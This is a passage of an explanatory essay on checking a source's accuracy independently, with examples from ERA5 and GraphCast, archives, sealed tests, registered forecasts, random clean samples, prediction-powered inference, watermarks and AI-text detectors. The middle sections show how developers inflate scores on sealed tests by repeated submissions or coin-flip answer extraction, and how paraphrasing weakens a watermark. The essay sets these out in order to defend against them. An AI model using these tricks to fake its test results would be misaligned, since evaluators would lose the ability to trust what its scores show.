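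Switching from one analysis to another would have been a weaker test, because two analyses can share an error. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that temperature rankings could reverse when only the reference changed, and they warn that agreement between references doesn't show that either is right. They cite an error that Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*. On about 7% of mornings, the AI model GraphCast forecast temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands some 5°C lower than ERA5's. The researchers had set out to study GraphCast's mistakes, but found that ERA5 was wrong in these cases. Some local stations had supplied readings from the wrong time of day, which made ERA5 too warm. ECMWF's daily analysis had the same fault, so comparing it with ERA5 would not have exposed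 the error.

GraphCast helped correct ERA5 despite being trained on that dataset. The bad readings entered ERA5 on only some mornings, so GraphCast mostly learned to ignore them. If they had raised the temperature by 5°C every morning, GraphCast would probably have learned to forecast the extra 5°C, and its forecasts would have matched ERA5.

Governments pay for most weather stations, and many of the places where a check would be most useful have few of them. In the affected part of Ethiopia, an area of about 700 by 700 kilometres, ECMWF typically had 20 to 30 surface readings. The oceans have fewer still. This scarcity is a good reason to keep using analyses. The Canadian Meteorological Centre's *Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP) Model Verification* describes scoring forecasts against both analyses and balloon measurements. A cheaper precaution is to hold some observations back. Ménard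 and Deshaies-Jacques did this for air pollution in *Evaluation of Analysis by Cross-Validation*, leaving some monitoring stations out of the analysis and then using them to test it.

Even a thermometer reading can lose some of its independence from forecast models after it is taken. *Observations and their importance in the verification process* explains that some centres screen out faulty reports by comparing each one with a model's short forecast. ERA5, for example, rejects a surface temperature reading that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5°C. This usually catches mistimed readings like the Ethiopian ones. But if the model underestimates a freak heatwave by 8°C, the same rule discards correct readings that would have shown the error. A centre that scored its forecasts only against the readings that passed would therefore leave its worst errors out of the score.

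### Archives

A record older than the source can't have been copied from it. A reader who doubts what a chatbot says about a medieval battle can check an encyclopedia printed in 1990. Dated copies of a record can also show whether someone has changed it since, as the Wayback Machine's copies of Grokipedia did.

A chatbot checked against a 1990 encyclopedia may have learned the answer from that encyclopedia, in which case the match is due to leakage. An archive also can't settle a question that arose after it closed. The 1990 encyclopedia doesn't cover last month's election, and its population figures are decades out of date. If a chatbot is right about 95% of older facts and 60% of recent ones, a check against the archive measures only the 95%. The gap between what the archive covers and what people ask about widens every year, because the archive stays the same while people ask about newer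 things.

An archive can lose its independence from a language model when its keepers use the model to maintain it. For example, if a library uses the model to repair the text of a badly scanned newspaper from 1952, readers may mistake the model's guess at a smudged name for the name originally printed. The library can prevent this by keeping the original image and marking every repair.

### Sealed tests and registered forecasts

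A test's owner can write new questions and keep the answers secret. Developers submit their models and receive only a score. This prevents them from copying the answers, but they can still learn a little about the answers from each score.

Suppose a sealed test has 400 questions and a developer submits fifty versions of a model, each of which is right 80% of the time. Chance alone will spread their scores by about two points in either direction, and the best of the fifty will score about 84.5% on average. If the developer publishes that result, the public will see an improvement of about 4.5 points that doesn't exist.

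A developer can also deliberately extract answers from a test's scores. For example, on a test of 400 yes-or-no questions, a team that knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flip. The team reverses every answer on any sheet that scores below half, which leaves the sheets right slightly more than half the time. It then takes a majority vote of the sheets on each question. The resulting sheet will score about 65%, although the team would still get only about half of any new questions right.

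The owner can slow this down by limiting submissions, rounding the scores, or keeping a second test for a single final use. Eventually somebody has to pay experts to write new questions. This is expensive, and the companies with the most money to spend on it are often those whose models the test will grade. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the owner has to send the questions there to test it.

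A forecast registered before the event doesn't need to be secret, because nobody knows the answer yet. The forecaster writes down a precise claim, and a third party dates it. The third party must publish all the forecasts, including the failures. Otherwise a swindler can send 1,024 people different forecasts of ten football matches, covering every possible combination of winners. One recipient will get ten correct forecasts in a row and may conclude that the sender is exceptionally skilled.

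The main drawback of registering forecasts is the wait. A source that makes twenty forecasts a year needs twenty years to build up 400 results, and by then it may have changed completely. Registration also doesn't help when a forecast influences the outcome, as the bank's forecast of defaults does. Someone must also decide what happened. If the judge asks the chatbot that made the forecast whether a protest drew more than 10,000 people, the check isn't independent, even if the forecast was dated in advance.

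### Four hundred clean checks

The woman in the library can avoid the gazetteer. She draws 400 claims at random from the almanac and pays clerks to establish the facts without using either book. They find that 320 are true, so she estimates the almanac's accuracy at 80%. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/400, or two percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 76% to 84%.

Now suppose she compares a million claims with a gazetteer in which half of the entries repeat the almanac's. About 90% will match, with a 95% interval of ±0.06 percentage points. This estimate is far more precise than the clerks', but it is ten points too high.

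The million checks would be more accurate than the 400 only if the librarian had copied less than about 10% of the entries, which would keep the bias under two points. The woman couldn't tell from the shelves how many were copied, but her clean sample can help her find out. She looks up the almanac's 80 false claims from that sample in the gazetteer. If 40 of them appear there, about half of the almanac's errors would pass a check against it.

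She needs 400 checks whether the almanac contains ten thousand claims or ten million. Halving the interval would take four times as many. Rare errors are also hard to find. If one claim in a thousand were false, there would be a 67% chance that a sample of 400 contained no false claims.

The sample must also be random. If the publisher chose the claims, or the clerks skipped the remote villages, the 80% would describe only the claims they checked. Suppose the clerks can't establish the truth about 40 of the 400 claims, and 288 of the other 360 are true. The share of true claims among those they could settle is still 80%, but the accuracy for the whole sample could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on the unsettled 40. The almanac's compiler was probably also wrong most often about facts that are hard to verify.

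At £50 a claim, the clerks would cost £20,000, far more than any single reader would pay to assess an almanac. All its readers would benefit from the result, but each would prefer that someone else paid for it. The publisher might be glad to pay, but would also have an interest in which clerks were hired.

### Making a clean sample go further

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a few reliable labels with many cheap ones from an AI system. The method makes no assumptions about how the AI system works or how accurate it is. It uses the reliable labels to measure the AI's average error, then subtracts that error from the estimate based on the AI's labels.

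Suppose an AI judge checks 100,000 of a chatbot's claims and passes 90% of them. People then independently verify 400 claims chosen at random.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 320 | 0 |
| Claim is false | 40 | 40 |

The judge passed 360 of the 400 claims, but only 320 were true, so it overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by ten points. Subtracting those ten points from 90% gives an estimate of 80%. The 400 human labels alone would have given the same estimate, but with an interval of 3.9 points on either side. Adding the judge's labels narrows that to 2.9 points, which would otherwise have taken about 700 human labels.

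The interval narrows because people and the judge disagree on only one claim in ten, which makes the average disagreement easier to estimate than the accuracy itself. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that AI labels that explain half of the variation in the true labels cut the number of human checks roughly in half. So even a very good judge can't replace the clean sample, but it can reduce the size needed.

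A bad judge can make things worse. If it passed 90% of claims at random, subtracting its errors would only add noise, and the interval would widen to 4.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the AI labels an adjustable weight *w*. In the form used by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

w × (average AI label in the large sample) + average of (human label − w × AI label) in the small sample

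Setting *w* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human checks. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the AI labels are biased. The weight that gives the narrowest interval can be estimated from the data.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the method requires both samples to be random draws from the same population, and that the AI system must not have trained on the small one. Random selection matters for the same reason as in the Begg and Greenes correction. If people verify only the claims that look suspicious, they will measure the judge's errors on those claims and then subtract them from the results for all the others.

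The human labels must also be right, but people who see the judge's verdicts may adopt them. Suppose they do this for half of the 40 false claims that the judge passed. They then record 340 claims as true, the correction shrinks to five points, and the estimate rises to 85%. The interval narrows from 2.9 points to 2.1 because the people and the judge disagree less. If the people accepted every verdict, the estimate would be 90%, give or take 0.2 points. The reported uncertainty falls as the estimate becomes less accurate, so a hospital that checks a clinical AI judge this way should hide the judge's verdicts from the doctors who label the claims.

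### Provenance labels and AI-text detectors

It would take less work to keep the existing record and remove whatever the source contributed. A provenance label is a note attached to a text or image that identifies who or what made it. Honest contributors can add one with almost no effort, but anyone can delete it, and a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the choice of words. Before each word, the developer's software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. Ordinary writing takes about half its words from the favoured half. If 130 words out of 200 come from that half, the text is almost certainly watermarked, because fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would have so many. If somebody then rewrites half of the words, the count falls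 to about 115, which roughly one ordinary text in fifty would reach by chance. Longer texts give a clearer signal, but only a developer who chose to add the watermark can look for it.

Detectors such as Pangram identify AI text by the general habits of AI writing, so they work without the developer's help. The tests on old Wikipedia edits showed that Pangram rarely mistakes human prose for AI text, but there is much less evidence about how much AI text it misses, especially after editing.

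Even a perfect detector of chatbot text would miss answers that people put into their own words, as the writer who asked ChatGPT for a list of films did. Suppose editors add 10,000 entries to a gazetteer, of which 2,000 are pasted from a chatbot, 2,000 are chatbot answers in the editors' own words, and 6,000 come from independent research. A perfect detector would remove the pasted entries, and the contaminated share would fall from 40% to 25%. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time would then match 85% of the entries instead of 88%.

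The detector could also remove good evidence. If a clerk counts the inhabitants of a village and asks a chatbot to tidy up her report, her figure is still independent even though the prose is AI-written. Asking contributors where they got each fact would deal with both cases, as long as they remember and answer honestly. The chatbot's developer could also keep all of its answers and let editors search them for claims with the same meaning. That might catch a paraphrase, but it raises serious privacy problems, and the editors would be relying on a log that belongs to the source.

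### Catching checkers who consult the source

A clerk who earns £50 for each fact can save a day's travel by looking the fact up in the almanac. If clerks did this for a quarter of the 400 claims, the woman would estimate the almanac's accuracy at 85%, with an interval from about 81.5% to 88.5%, which excludes the true figure of 80%.

She can discourage this by leaving the almanac's answers out of her questions to the clerks. For example, she can ask "How many people live in this village?" instead of "Is it true that 12,400 people live in this village?" However, a clerk who owns the almanac can still look up the answer.

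The woman can use the almanac's known errors to detect copying. After an honest first round, she has 80 claims that she knows are false, and she mixes 20 of them into the next batch. A clerk who copies will repeat the almanac's wrong figures exactly. If he consults the almanac for one claim in ten, he has an 88% chance of copying at least one of the 20 errors. If he consults it for one claim in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, but copying at that rate would raise her estimate by only 0.2 points.

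The same trick works with a chatbot as long as its errors stay the same. An update may correct some of the known errors, and those traps will stop working. The woman then needs another honest round to find new errors, so she has to find at least a few clerks she can watch at work.
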